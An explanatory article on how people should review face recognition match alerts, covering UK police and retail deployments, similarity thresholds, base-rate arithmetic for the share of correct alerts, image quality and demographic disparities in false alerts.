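# Human Review of Face Recognition and Other Algorithmic Alerts: What to Check Before Acting on a Match

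## What a match alert is and what the reviewer is there to do

Face recognition software compares images of faces and scores how alike each pair is. When the score is high enough, the software sends an alert that a person appears to match an entry on a list. Police forces use these alerts to find wanted people in a crowd, shops use them to spot banned customers, and immigration officers use them at ports. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were scanning live crowds, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology.

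An alert does not establish who somebody is, so a person, usually a guard or an officer, should look at the match before any action and be able to reject it. This review is meaningful when the reviewer is able, equipped and authorised to reject the alert, and examines whether it is right before anyone acts. Ceremonial review can look the same to an observer, but it could hardly have changed the outcome, as when an officer glances at the screen and then does what he was already going to do.

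### From a stored photograph to an officer on the pavement

The process begins weeks or years before anyone walks past a camera, with a watchlist of people whose appearance should trigger an alert. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has about 17,000 people on its watchlist, and most of their pictures come from custody, as Reuters reported in *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Straits Times). Each stored picture is called an enrolment image, and the software compares new faces with it.

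The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, national guidance for forces in England and Wales, divides the technical work into six stages. Software first measures the facial features in each enrolment image and turns them into a set of numbers called a template. All later searches use templates, not photographs. Each algorithm has its own kind of template, so a force that changes its algorithm has to remake every template from the original images, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022).

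On the street, a passer-by walks through the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's view where the picture is good enough to use. The software finds the face in the video frame, makes a template from this new image (the probe image) and compares that template with the ones on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score is above the threshold, which the Met sets at 0.64, the system raises an alert.

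A similarity score measures how close two templates are, not the probability that the two images show the same person. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance, and the scale is a matter of convention. The Met is also testing a phone app whose scores run to 9,999, with a threshold of 6,600. A journalist from The Telegraph, who had given the police his photograph for the test, scored 8,900. Cybernews' *Met Police test new facial recognition app that identifies suspects within seconds* called this an "accuracy rating", which is a misreading, because finding out how often pairs that close show the same person requires a separate measurement.

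With a lower match threshold, the system misses fewer people on the list but wrongly flags more people who aren't on it. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing how many of each error reviewers and the public will face.

An alert goes to an operator (at the Met, an officer in a control van), who compares the two images and helps a colleague on the street decide whether to approach the person. The College calls this step adjudication. Besides the faces, it expects officers to consider whether the person was looking down, smoking or wearing a head covering, whether there was glare, rain or poor light, and how the algorithm performs. Officers who approach someone still have to find out who the person is.

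The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives figures for each deployment. On 18 March in Wood Green, north London, the cameras scanned an estimated 31,360 faces in five and a quarter hours against a watchlist of 17,338. The system produced 22 alerts from more than 540 million possible pairs of faces. The Met counted 20 alerts as true and two as false, meaning the person was not the one on the watchlist. Officers made ten arrests, recorded one other outcome, and took no action on eleven alerts. Even if both false alerts are among those eleven, officers took no action on nine people whom the Met counted as correctly matched, so identity is only part of what an officer has to decide.

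### Searching backwards

All this describes live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for faces that resemble one in a previously recorded image. According to the Metropolitan Police, these probe images typically come from CCTV, mobile phones or members of the public. Their quality can be poor. Reuters reported that CCTV images are not accurate enough for the live watchlist, but an investigator may have no better image of a burglar.

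A retrospective search also produces a different output, a candidate list that ranks the most similar faces in the database. Someone always comes first, even if the burglar has never been in custody and the police hold no picture of him. That man's rank shows that nobody else in the database resembled the probe image more, but not that the burglar is in the database.

A live system may raise no alerts, as on 5 August 2026, when the Met's cameras scanned about 1,700 faces in Leytonstone, east London. An organisation can also set a minimum score for a candidate list, so a search may return no candidates. But the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, nearly a thousand times as many as the Met's live watchlist, and every extra record adds another chance of a close lookalike.

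Under the Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, the user must not assume that a candidate is a match because it ranks high. A user who accepts a candidate must write down which features look similar and confirm that they considered image quality, lighting and the time between the two photographs. The report then goes to the investigator as an intelligence lead, with a warning that it is not an expert comparison. However, a user who doubts a match because of, say, bad lighting should consider asking a colleague before rejecting it, while the same passage has no such step for a user who is about to accept one. If both kinds of error matter, a second opinion is at least as useful before an acceptance, because a wrong one can put an uninvolved person's name into an investigation.

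*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, explains how the reviewer's task differs between live and retrospective searches. In a live deployment, the police may already know whom they want and why, and must check whether the passer-by is that person. A retrospective search may give investigators a name for the first time, and they must then find out whether that person had anything to do with the offence. For that they need corroboration, which means evidence of identity that does not come from the match itself or from a second officer comparing the same two pictures.

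In an intermediate form, officers photograph a person in front of them and search custody images by phone. The Met began a six-month pilot of this in November 2026. Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices* reported that the system returns only the highest-ranked match above a threshold, so a search may return no match. The officer can also talk to the person, which an investigator working from a CCTV image cannot do.

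### What an alert can lead to

The mildest response to a match alert is to watch the person discreetly. An officer may instead approach them to ask questions or request identification. A shop may refuse entry or tell someone to leave, in front of other customers. Police may detain, search and finally arrest the person. After a retrospective search, investigators can also check police records or compare the lead with other information in the case, which can expose a bad match before the person hears of it.

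Reuters watched two live alerts about half an hour apart in Victoria, central London. Officers questioned one man briefly and let him go; the police later explained that his alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. They handcuffed the other man and took him into custody. Both alerts came from the same system, but a mistake would have harmed the man taken into custody far more.

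Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* that the human involvement an organisation needs depends on the use and the risk of harm. Where face recognition opens a door for staff, a person may only need to make sure that the system works and offer a second opinion. Before anyone stops a member of the public, a person should scrutinise the match, and that input has to be active and able to influence the outcome.

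Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement at UK ports, a police officer reviews the image and, if satisfied, refers it to an immigration officer, who reviews it again. If both agree, a description of the passenger goes to another immigration officer, who approaches the passenger and establishes their identity, nationality and status. A stop must never follow automatically from an alert, and officers should make enough further enquiries to be satisfied of their grounds before they arrest or detain anyone. As an exception, if a person will not comply, the officer may act on an honest belief and check as soon as practicable afterwards.

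Fast alerts leave little time for review. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that Facewatch, a company that runs face recognition for shops, planned to alert UK police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters a store. That is only enough time for a glance, so any serious checking would have to happen after the police receive the alert.

### The two things a reviewer has to find out

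A reviewer needs to know whether a particular alert is right and whether the system's alerts are usually right in those conditions. Public descriptions of the job often include only the first. For example, in a British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, the officer who receives an alert compares the two images and decides whether they match.

The software picked this pair because the faces are alike. In Wood Green, it picked 22 pairs out of hundreds of millions. A false alert from a working system is therefore likely to be a lookalike, and a reviewer who finds that the faces look alike has mostly just confirmed why the software raised the alert.

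Suppose that 19 out of 20 alerts are right in one shop, but only one out of 20 in another. A guard in each shop looks at a pair of photographs with the same jaw and hairline and feels fairly sure they match. The guard in the first shop probably has the right person, while the guard in the second is probably looking at an innocent customer, unless he is very good at comparing faces. The screen doesn't show this difference, so without the system's record, neither guard can judge how likely the alert is to be right.

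The missing figure is the share of alerts that are right (true alerts divided by all alerts), which statisticians call positive predictive value. In Wood Green it was 20 out of 22, or about 91%. The Met's table instead gives the false alert rate, 0.006% for that day, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people scanned who are not on the list. (The College divides by everyone who passes, which makes almost no difference because hardly anyone who passes is on the list.) Both figures are correct, but the reviewer has to judge an alert, and only the 91% directly measures how often alerts were right.

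The photographs are still useful, because a careful look will catch some obvious false alerts. In the year to September 2025, the Met counted ten people whom its live system had falsely flagged. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that four were not stopped, and Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reported that officers spoke briefly to the other six. Reviewers therefore caught at most four of the ten errors before an officer approached the person. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they give little reason to treat the visual check as a reliable filter. Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it.

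An officer who knows how often the system's alerts are right still needs to compare the photographs. If nine alerts in ten are right and the officer therefore stops everyone the system flags, no alert has been reviewed, and about one in ten of the people stopped will have been stopped by mistake.

Other alerts have the same structure. A number plate reader may misread a character or rely on an outdated list, a bank's software may match a customer's name to someone else's on a sanctions list, and a fraud model may flag an honest claim. In each case the reviewer needs to know how often such alerts have been right, as well as the facts of this one. A fraud flag differs from a face match in that there is no second photograph to compare.

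### Who has to know what

A guard or officer cannot work out a system's reliability from the screen, because one person sees too few alerts and may never learn how they turned out. The organisation has to measure reliability beforehand and give reviewers the result in a form they can use.

The College's guidance requires forces to test vendors' claims, set a target false alert rate in policy, and reassess performance when they put the system to a new use. Forces can also put their own staff on a test watchlist and send them through the crowd to count how many the system misses. That test is worth doing, but it doesn't measure false alerts, which a reviewer with an alert on the screen needs to know about. The British government also plans to make forces show independent test evidence that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils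 plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

Measurement is useful only if somebody acts on the results. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. A reviewer working on the street could not have made that decision and would not have had the evidence for it.

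The organisation also has to measure its reviewers. It can track their rejection rate (the share of alerts they turn down) and add seeded alerts, which it knows to be wrong, to test whether reviewers notice. It also has to keep up their training. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, an ICO audit found that the Met was not refreshing its live recognition training or officially recording who had completed it.

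The reviewer's remaining job is to notice when an alert falls outside the conditions that the organisation measured. For example, the enrolment image may be twelve years old, it may have started to rain, or someone may have moved the camera so that it now captures faces from above. The measured figure does not cover such an alert, so the reviewer should stop relying on that figure and either reject the alert or look for more evidence before anyone acts. If the same fault keeps recurring, dealing with each alert separately is not enough. Under the Home Office's procedures, the operator must report concerns about performance to the commander, who can suspend the deployment.

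Human review fails when the organisation leaves its own share of the work to the reviewer. After tests found bias in an algorithm from Cognitec, one of the main suppliers to British police, officials wrote in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that policing was confident that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from it. They may be right, and they asked the police inspectorate to look into the issue. But to correct for a bias, a reviewer needs more than an instruction to take care. Someone has to explain which faces the algorithm gets wrong more often, and by how much.

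## How likely it is that an alert is right

The share of alerts that are right depends partly on who walks into the shop, so a vendor cannot tell a guard in advance what it will be there. Calculating it requires knowing how many people on the watchlist pass the camera, how many of them the system catches, and how often it flags someone who isn't on the list.

### Working out the share

Suppose one million faces pass a camera and 20 of them belong to listed people. The system catches 18 of them. It also flags one in every 10,000 of the other faces, which makes 100 false alerts. Reviewers therefore receive 118 alerts, and 18 of those, or 15%, are right.

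If the false alert rate is instead one per 300,000 and everything else stays the same, there are about three false alerts, and 84% of alerts are right.

As a formula:

share of alerts that are right = (L × c) ÷ (L × c + U × f)

L is the number of listed people who pass, c is the share of them that the system catches, U is the number of unlisted people who pass, and f is the false alert rate. In almost any crowd, U is thousands of times larger than L, so even a tiny false alert rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

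### What a competent reviewer adds

Give both systems the same reviewer, who rejects 80% of false alerts and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. (These are assumed figures, and 80% may be generous when the false alerts are lookalikes.)

| | One false alert per 10,000 faces | One false alert per 300,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | 100 | 3.3 |
| Share right before review | 15% | 84% |
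| True alerts the reviewer passes on | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| False alerts the reviewer passes on | 20 | 0.7 |
| Share right after review | 45% | 96% |

With the worse system, most of the people an officer approaches after review are still the wrong people. The reviewer did well to remove 80 of the 100 false alerts, but the system produced so many that the remaining 20 still outnumber the correct alerts.

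The reason is easier to see with odds. Before review, the odds that an alert from the worse system is right are 18 to 100. The reviewer passes 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 90/20, or 4.5, whichever system the alerts came from. The odds after review are therefore 81 to 100, so an alert that passes is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. For nine in ten of the passed alerts to be right, the reviewer would have to multiply the odds by 50. A reviewer who still passed 90% of the true alerts would then have to pass fewer than 2% of the false ones.

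A second reviewer looks at the same two photographs as the first, so a lookalike who fools one will often fool the other. If their mistakes were independent, each review would multiply the odds that an alert is right by 4.5, and 78% of the alerts that both passed on would be right. Because their mistakes overlap, the actual share is lower.

### The same supplier's software in two places

Two British trials show how much the chance that an alert is right depends on the crowd. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met's fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. British Transport Police, who cover the railways, began a trial at London stations in February 2026. By June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with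 one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The total later passed 500,000 faces, but there was still only one false match and the technology had led directly to no arrests, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

Both forces use versions of NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* (2026) names the railway version as the M40. Their false alert rates look similar, at roughly one in half a million faces, though one false alert at the stations is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But nearly every alert in Croydon was right, while the only one at the stations by June was wrong. The forces' watchlists differed,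 and the trials can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the place. Whatever the cause, either few listed people were walking past the station cameras or the system was missing them, and in both cases an alert there deserved much less trust.

Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the Met has not released its full evaluation of the Croydon pilot, so outsiders can't verify that there was only one false alert. The force's deployment log is at least consistent with that count. Its twelve Croydon entries from January to March 2026 show 161 alerts, one of them false.

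The same log shows that the share of passers-by who are on a watchlist varies within one city. In three deployments in Brixton, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 109,000 faces and received 75 alerts. In four at Leicester Square, they scanned about 111,000 and received 18. The threshold was the same and the watchlists were similar in size. None of these alerts was recorded as false. If there had also been one false alert per 10,000 faces, 87% of the Brixton alerts would have been right, but only 62% of those at Leicester Square.

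### What "99% accurate" leaves out

In the example with 100 false alerts, the system makes 102 mistakes in a million faces (100 false alerts and two misses). Its overall accuracy is about 99.99%, but 85% of its alerts are wrong. A system that never raised an alert would have a higher overall accuracy, 99.998%, because it would be wrong only about the 20 listed people.

Advertised figures often measure how often a search finds a person who is in the database, not how likely an alert is to be right. Many of them come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests vendors' algorithms on large collections of photographs. NIST (2021) reports two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database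 that return someone. Both rates depend on the threshold and the number of people in the database, so neither means much without that information.

In July 2024 one of NEC's algorithms missed 0.15% of enrolled people at a false positive rate of 0.001, or one search in a thousand. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) restated this as being right "99.85 percent" of the time, which leaves out the false positive rate that readers need to work out how many alerts would be right. Suppose that every face in the crowd of a million triggered a search with those error rates. The system would raise about 20 correct alerts, one for each listed person, and about 1,000 false ones, so about 2% of alerts would be right. A real street system should do far better, because its list is much shorter than the databases of millions that NIST uses.

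The best algorithms have probably improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, announced in August 2026 that it ranked first in NIST's mugshot tests, including one against 12 million identities, and that it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. But a reviewer can't use a ranking or a percentage cut without knowing the error rate itself.

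Poor images also raise error rates, sometimes by a lot. For *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a NIST study, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) used a main collection of 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people. They also ran smaller tests on less controlled pictures. Their follow-up, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, included side views, webcam images, and photographs by journalists and amateurs. When a vendor quotes a single figure, it tends to come from tests on easier images. IDEMIA's 99.88% in 2023, for example, was a mugshot result, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

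Test images also need checking. NIST found that its mugshot sets included pictures of faces in tattoos, on T-shirts, and in photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. After NIST removed these and some profile views, every algorithm's miss rate fell.

Some claims use the right measure but rest on too few cases. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. If one alert in thirty were wrong, 61 correct alerts in a row would still happen about one time in eight.

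The Home Office's trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 had the same problem. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reported that the system scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert. A system that raises one false alert per 10,000 faces would also scan 7,500 faces without one almost half the time, yet 85% of such a system's alerts were wrong in the million-face example. The trial's target was a false alert rate of 0.1%, or one per 1,000 faces. A system that only just met that target would raise 1,000 false alerts in the million-face example, and fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right.

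### Why the score cannot settle it

A higher similarity score is stronger evidence that two images show the same person. But the score comes from the two images alone, and the chance that the alert is right also depends on how many people on the watchlist are in the area.

Suppose that half of all listed people score 0.70 or more when they pass a camera, and so does one unlisted person in 10,000. In a crowd of a million with 20 listed people, 10 listed and about 100 unlisted people reach that score, so an alert at that level is right about 9% of the time. If the crowd instead has 2,000 listed people, 1,000 listed and about 100 unlisted people reach it, and the same alert is right about 91% of the time. A vendor could display a probability instead of a score, but it would hold only for crowds like the one used to calculate it.

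Any threshold will also miss some true matches, flag some strangers, or both, because their scores overlap. Two images of the same person mostly score high and images of two strangers mostly score low, but a wanted man looking down at his phone may score lower against his own custody picture than a stranger who resembles him.

With invented but plausible numbers, a loose threshold might catch 19 of the 20 listed people and produce 1,000 false alerts, so 2% of alerts would be right and one listed person would walk by unnoticed. The middle threshold, used in the first example, catches 18 with 100 false alerts, so 15% of alerts are right and two people are missed. A strict threshold might catch 14 with three false alerts, so 82% of alerts would be right and six people would be missed.

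Which setting is best depends on how harmful a miss and a mistaken stop each are, which the software can't determine. Human review only partly makes up for the extra false alerts from a loose setting. A reviewer can reject a false alert but never sees a person the system missed, which favors the loose setting, but the reviewer in the earlier example only multiplies the odds that an alert is right by 4.5. With 1,000 false alerts and 19 true ones, about 8% of the alerts passed on would be right, and officers would approach around 200 innocent people to find 17 listed ones.

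### Longer lists and closer lookalikes

False alerts grow roughly in step with the list. If the chance that a stranger matches any one entry is p, and the list has N entries, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is very small this is close to N × p, so a list twice as long produces about twice as many false alerts. (The formula treats entries as independent, which isn't quite true of real faces. Brothers resemble each other, and error rates differ between groups of people.)

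The Met's live system produces about one false alert per 300,000 faces with a list of around 17,000, or one false match in roughly five billion comparisons. The Police National Database is much larger. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that it holds more than 19 million custody images (other counts are lower) and that police run over 25,000 searches a month. At the live system's rate, about one search in 270 would give a false match, or some 90 a month. That assumes the live system's threshold and picture quality, but CCTV stills are usually worse. A blurred picture of the right man scores lower, so investigators must lower the threshold to find him, which produces more false matches.

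Suppose the operators lower the false match rate to one in a million comparisons between different people. Against a list of 17,000, about one search in 60 would give a false match. Against 19 million images, a search would return an average of 19 strangers, all of whom look very much like the person in the probe image.

A large search tends to return close lookalikes because the software picks the best match it can find, and the more faces it searches, the closer the most similar stranger will look. This makes a reviewer's ordinary sense of resemblance unreliable. Someone who has met a few thousand people has rarely seen two unrelated people who could pass for each other, so he reasonably takes a strong resemblance as a sign of identity. But after 19 million comparisons, he should expect a strong resemblance whether or not the right person is in the database.

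A search with no threshold, which NIST calls "investigation", always returns candidates, even when the person is not in the database. If half of the burglars a police force searches for have never been in custody, and so are not in its database, at least half of the top-ranked candidates will be wrong, however good the algorithm is.

Adding records can therefore produce both more correct matches and more false ones. The government has said it will consider giving police access to passport and driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update. A burglar with no record would then be more likely to appear in the results, and so would the innocent driver who looks most like him. Whether the results became more reliable overall would depend on how often each happened, which a force could measure before relying on the larger database.

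### What the Met's figures show

The best-known British figures for live facial recognition are the Metropolitan Police's own. The force counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and the deployments led to 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black.

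The announcement omits the total number of alerts, which is needed to calculate the share that were right, but the number of arrests gives a rough minimum. If each arrest followed a true alert, there were at least 962 true alerts and ten false ones, so about 99% or more were right. Other counts are consistent with this. South West Londoner calculated from deployment records that 0.56% of alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. The 2026 log lists about 2,880 alerts up to mid-October, 17 (0.6%) of them false.

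These results are good, and much better than in the example, where the same false alert rate left 16% of alerts wrong. The Met did better because its crowds produced more true alerts, roughly 300 per million faces compared with 18 in the example. It sends its cameras mainly to places that it classes as crime hotspots, and in Croydon 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place locally, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. If the force sent the cameras to quieter places, the share of alerts that are right would probably fall, even with the same software.

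The Met also judges for itself whether its alerts were right. The Straits Times reported that its officers decided the ten alerts were false. That judgement is probably sound when officers stop someone and establish who he is, but if nobody stops the person, they have only the pictures to go on. The 2026 log has separate columns for unconfirmed true alerts and unconfirmed false ones. About 50 alerts appear in the first and none in the second, so alerts that nobody could confirm were recorded as true. Even if all 50 were wrong, about 98% of the year's alerts would still have been right, but the number of false alerts would be nearly four times the Met's count.

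The log also contains small errors. It gives a false alert rate of 0.00008% for one October deployment in Uxbridge, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%. Somebody seems to have added a percent sign to the fraction without converting it, which makes the rate look a hundred times lower than it was.

Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. That raises a fair question about whom the Met puts on its list, but it doesn't mean the alerts were false.

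When nearly all alerts are right, most of the alerts a reviewer rejects can be right too. If the reviewer from the earlier example checks 1,000 alerts, of which 99.4% are right, he will catch about five false ones and wrongly reject 99 true ones, so 95% of the alerts he rejects will be correct. He still has reason to check each alert, because a mistaken stop falls on someone who did nothing to deserve it. But an officer who is merely unsure should probably look for more evidence, if there is time, before he either stops the person or lets the alert go.

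### Why the figures stay with the live system

None of this shows how far an investigator should trust a retrospective search, which uses a far larger database and often poorer images. The Met divides false alerts by the number of people who walk past, but a retrospective search has no equivalent number because it starts with one unidentified person. The useful figure would be the share of leads that proved to name the right person when investigators checked them against other evidence.

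A shop can't assume the figures apply to it either. It may use different software, a different threshold and a much shorter list. The shorter list would help, but if the shop builds it from its own CCTV, it will be using the kind of image that the Met considers not accurate enough for its live watchlist. The number of banned customers who come back will also vary between branches.

The harder problem for a shop is finding out that an alert was wrong. A police officer who stops someone can usually establish who he is, but a guard who tells a customer to leave may never learn his name. If the customer leaves without objecting, the shop has no reason to record a mistake. A shop that reports no false alerts could therefore still be regularly removing innocent people.

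## Whether the system was tested on images and people like these

A police force or shop relies on catch rates and false alert rates measured in tests on particular photographs of particular people. Those rates may not apply to a much worse photograph, or to someone from a group whose faces the software confuses more often.

### How a poor probe image changes the errors

Most faults in a probe image cause misses. Blur and low resolution remove the detail that distinguishes one face from another, so two images of the same person get a lower score, which may fall below the threshold. A stranger's score usually falls too. If the threshold stays the same, the system finds fewer listed people and flags fewer strangers.

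Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested face recognition on computer-generated faces, which allowed them to degrade the same picture in small steps. They chose 167 faces from a pool of 50,000 for the database, in proportions close to those of the US population. They searched it with 167 probe images, 83 of people in the database and 84 of people who were not. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution one at a time, and ran the procedure 256 times with an open-source algorithm at its recommended threshold.

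Misses rose as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False matches peaked when the image was close to its original quality and fell as it deteriorated. Lighting was a partial exception, because low contrast or too much brightness could produce many false matches. Cuellar and colleagues write in their discussion that both kinds of error increase as images get worse, but that doesn't fit their curves for false matches. The highest rate of false matches was about a twentieth of the highest rate of misses.

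A sharp picture therefore does not protect against a lookalike, and Cuellar and colleagues point out that investigators are least likely to question sharp pictures.

The experiment is limited because the database was tiny, the faces were artificial, and a real CCTV still may be blurred, dark and taken from above all at once. The result also depends on a fixed threshold. In a retrospective search with a lower threshold or none, blur that would make a live system miss someone can instead lead the search to give a detective an innocent person's name.

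Head angle and face coverings also affect accuracy. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), the accuracy of FaceNet, an older algorithm, fell to 63% on probe faces with large head rotations, glasses and masks. Newer algorithms should do better, but they too have less of the face to compare. Compression discards fine detail to make a file smaller, so it probably affects accuracy in a similar way to low resolution, though Cuellar and colleagues did not test it.

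Age mostly causes the system to miss matches, especially with children. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, cites research by the European Union's rights agency that found accuracy is generally much lower for children under 13, and that a match is more likely to fail when more than five years separate a childhood photograph from the new image. Injury, surgery and some illnesses can also change someone's face. Jennings, who authorises live deployments for Essex Police, writes that the force may flag that person's watchlist entry to warn operators that a match could be less accurate.

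Editing is harder for a reviewer to detect. Cuellar and colleagues describe a documented case in which a police officer pasted facial features from sharp photographs of other people onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching a database. The edit may have made the picture look better, but it also made the face less like the suspect's. Software that sharpens a face creates a similar problem when it fills in detail that the camera never recorded. A reviewer should therefore always see the original image next to any edited one.

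### When the stored image is at fault

A bad probe image affects one search, but the system compares a bad enrolment image with everyone who walks past. If that image resembles many faces, it can cause false alerts for as long as it stays on the watchlist.

Essex Police recorded four false alerts in the first 2.6 million faces it scanned, and it investigated all four. According to Jennings, the system raised about 350 correct alerts over the same period.

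The first false alert came in Southend in October 2024, after someone uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the original photograph. The other three came within nine days in August 2025. One involved a stored image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. Another involved a 9-kilobyte image and scored 55.19, just above the threshold of 55. The last involved a 216-kilobyte image and scored 75.46, but the image showed a missing child from the side.

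The force told its advisers that poor-quality uploads were the main reason for its false alerts, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), which record an independent committee's advice on data projects in Essex. That explanation fits the thumbnail and the 1.9-kilobyte file. It may also fit the 9-kilobyte file, since the force recommends 100 kilobytes, although Jennings calls that file "of reasonable quality". It fits the side view only if "quality" includes the angle of the head. The side-view alert also had a score far above the threshold, which would have misled anyone who took the score as a measure of certainty.

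These cases don't contradict Cuellar and colleagues' findings, because that study degraded only the probe images. A very small stored picture may contain so little detail that its template resembles those of many different people, but Essex did not establish whether this was the cause.

The force has since set a minimum width of 100 pixels for a face on the watchlist and raised the minimum for a live face from 50 pixels to 60. These rules should keep out thumbnails but would probably not have kept out the side view. Shops need such rules at least as much. The US Federal Trade Commission criticised the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for, among other things, using low-quality images.

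### Which groups the false alerts fall on

The largest published difference between groups in a British police system comes from the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's Cognitec algorithm with searches for people who were not in it. At a lower threshold setting, the algorithm wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, as Quinn reported. All else being equal, a match for a Black suspect at that setting is much weaker evidence than a match for a white suspect.

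A stricter threshold was available. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported that forces complained that the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and were allowed to use the less accurate one. The complaint has some merit, since a stricter threshold does miss some real suspects, but the number of potential suspects doesn't show how many of them were the right person.

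NPL found the problem in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about it only in late November 2025, judging by its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has since bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in tests, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update reported that the Home Office plans to let police forces use the new algorithm, made by Idemia, in 2027.

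NPL has also tested Corsight's Apollo 4, the live software that Essex uses. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) compared the recorded video with roughly 180,000 custody photographs of other people. A list that long produces enough false alerts to measure how often they occur. The researchers then divided the false alert rate by 10 or 100 to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000 or 1,800.

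These are the false alert rates with the full list:

| Threshold | False alerts | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 21 | 0.00% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 7 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| 60 | 2 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.33% |
| 63 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At a threshold of 45, the false alert rate for Black volunteers was about 29 times the rate for white volunteers. Higher thresholds removed most false alerts for everyone. At 55, the threshold Essex uses, seven false alerts were left, and they came from three people, none of them white. The National Physical Laboratory judged the system equitable at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

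But seven alerts from three people are too few to show that the groups have equal rates. At the lower thresholds, where there were more errors to count, the rates were clearly unequal, and the difference probably doesn't disappear completely at 55.

Corsight had given Essex more reassuring figures from tests by NIST in 2022. Jennings reports false match rates of 0.10% for white men, 0.07% for Black men, 0.05% for white women and 0.11% for Black women. Those figures may be correct for the version and photographs that NIST used, but they did not predict what NPL would find with British street video and custody images.

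Jennings also reports the gap as a "bias differential" of 0.0006, the highest of the four rates minus the lowest. When the rates are small, the difference between them is small too. If one group had one false alert per 10,000 faces and another had one per 100,000, the differential would be only 0.00009, even though the first group's rate was ten times as high.

### What eight cases out of ten can show

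The Met uses different software, from NEC. When NPL tested it, an imbalance affecting Black people became statistically significant at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The Met's live threshold is 0.64, which is stricter.

The Met's live face recognition system falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of whom were Black. The BBC reported that the force called this "a very small sample size" and said any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant.

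Ten cases is a small sample, but the imbalance is large. If 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about 1% of the time. Even if half the passers-by were Black, it would happen only about 5% of the time. These figures treat the ten alerts as independent, which they might not be if one bad stored image caused several of them. To support its claim, the Met would have to show who walked past its cameras and how it did the calculation.

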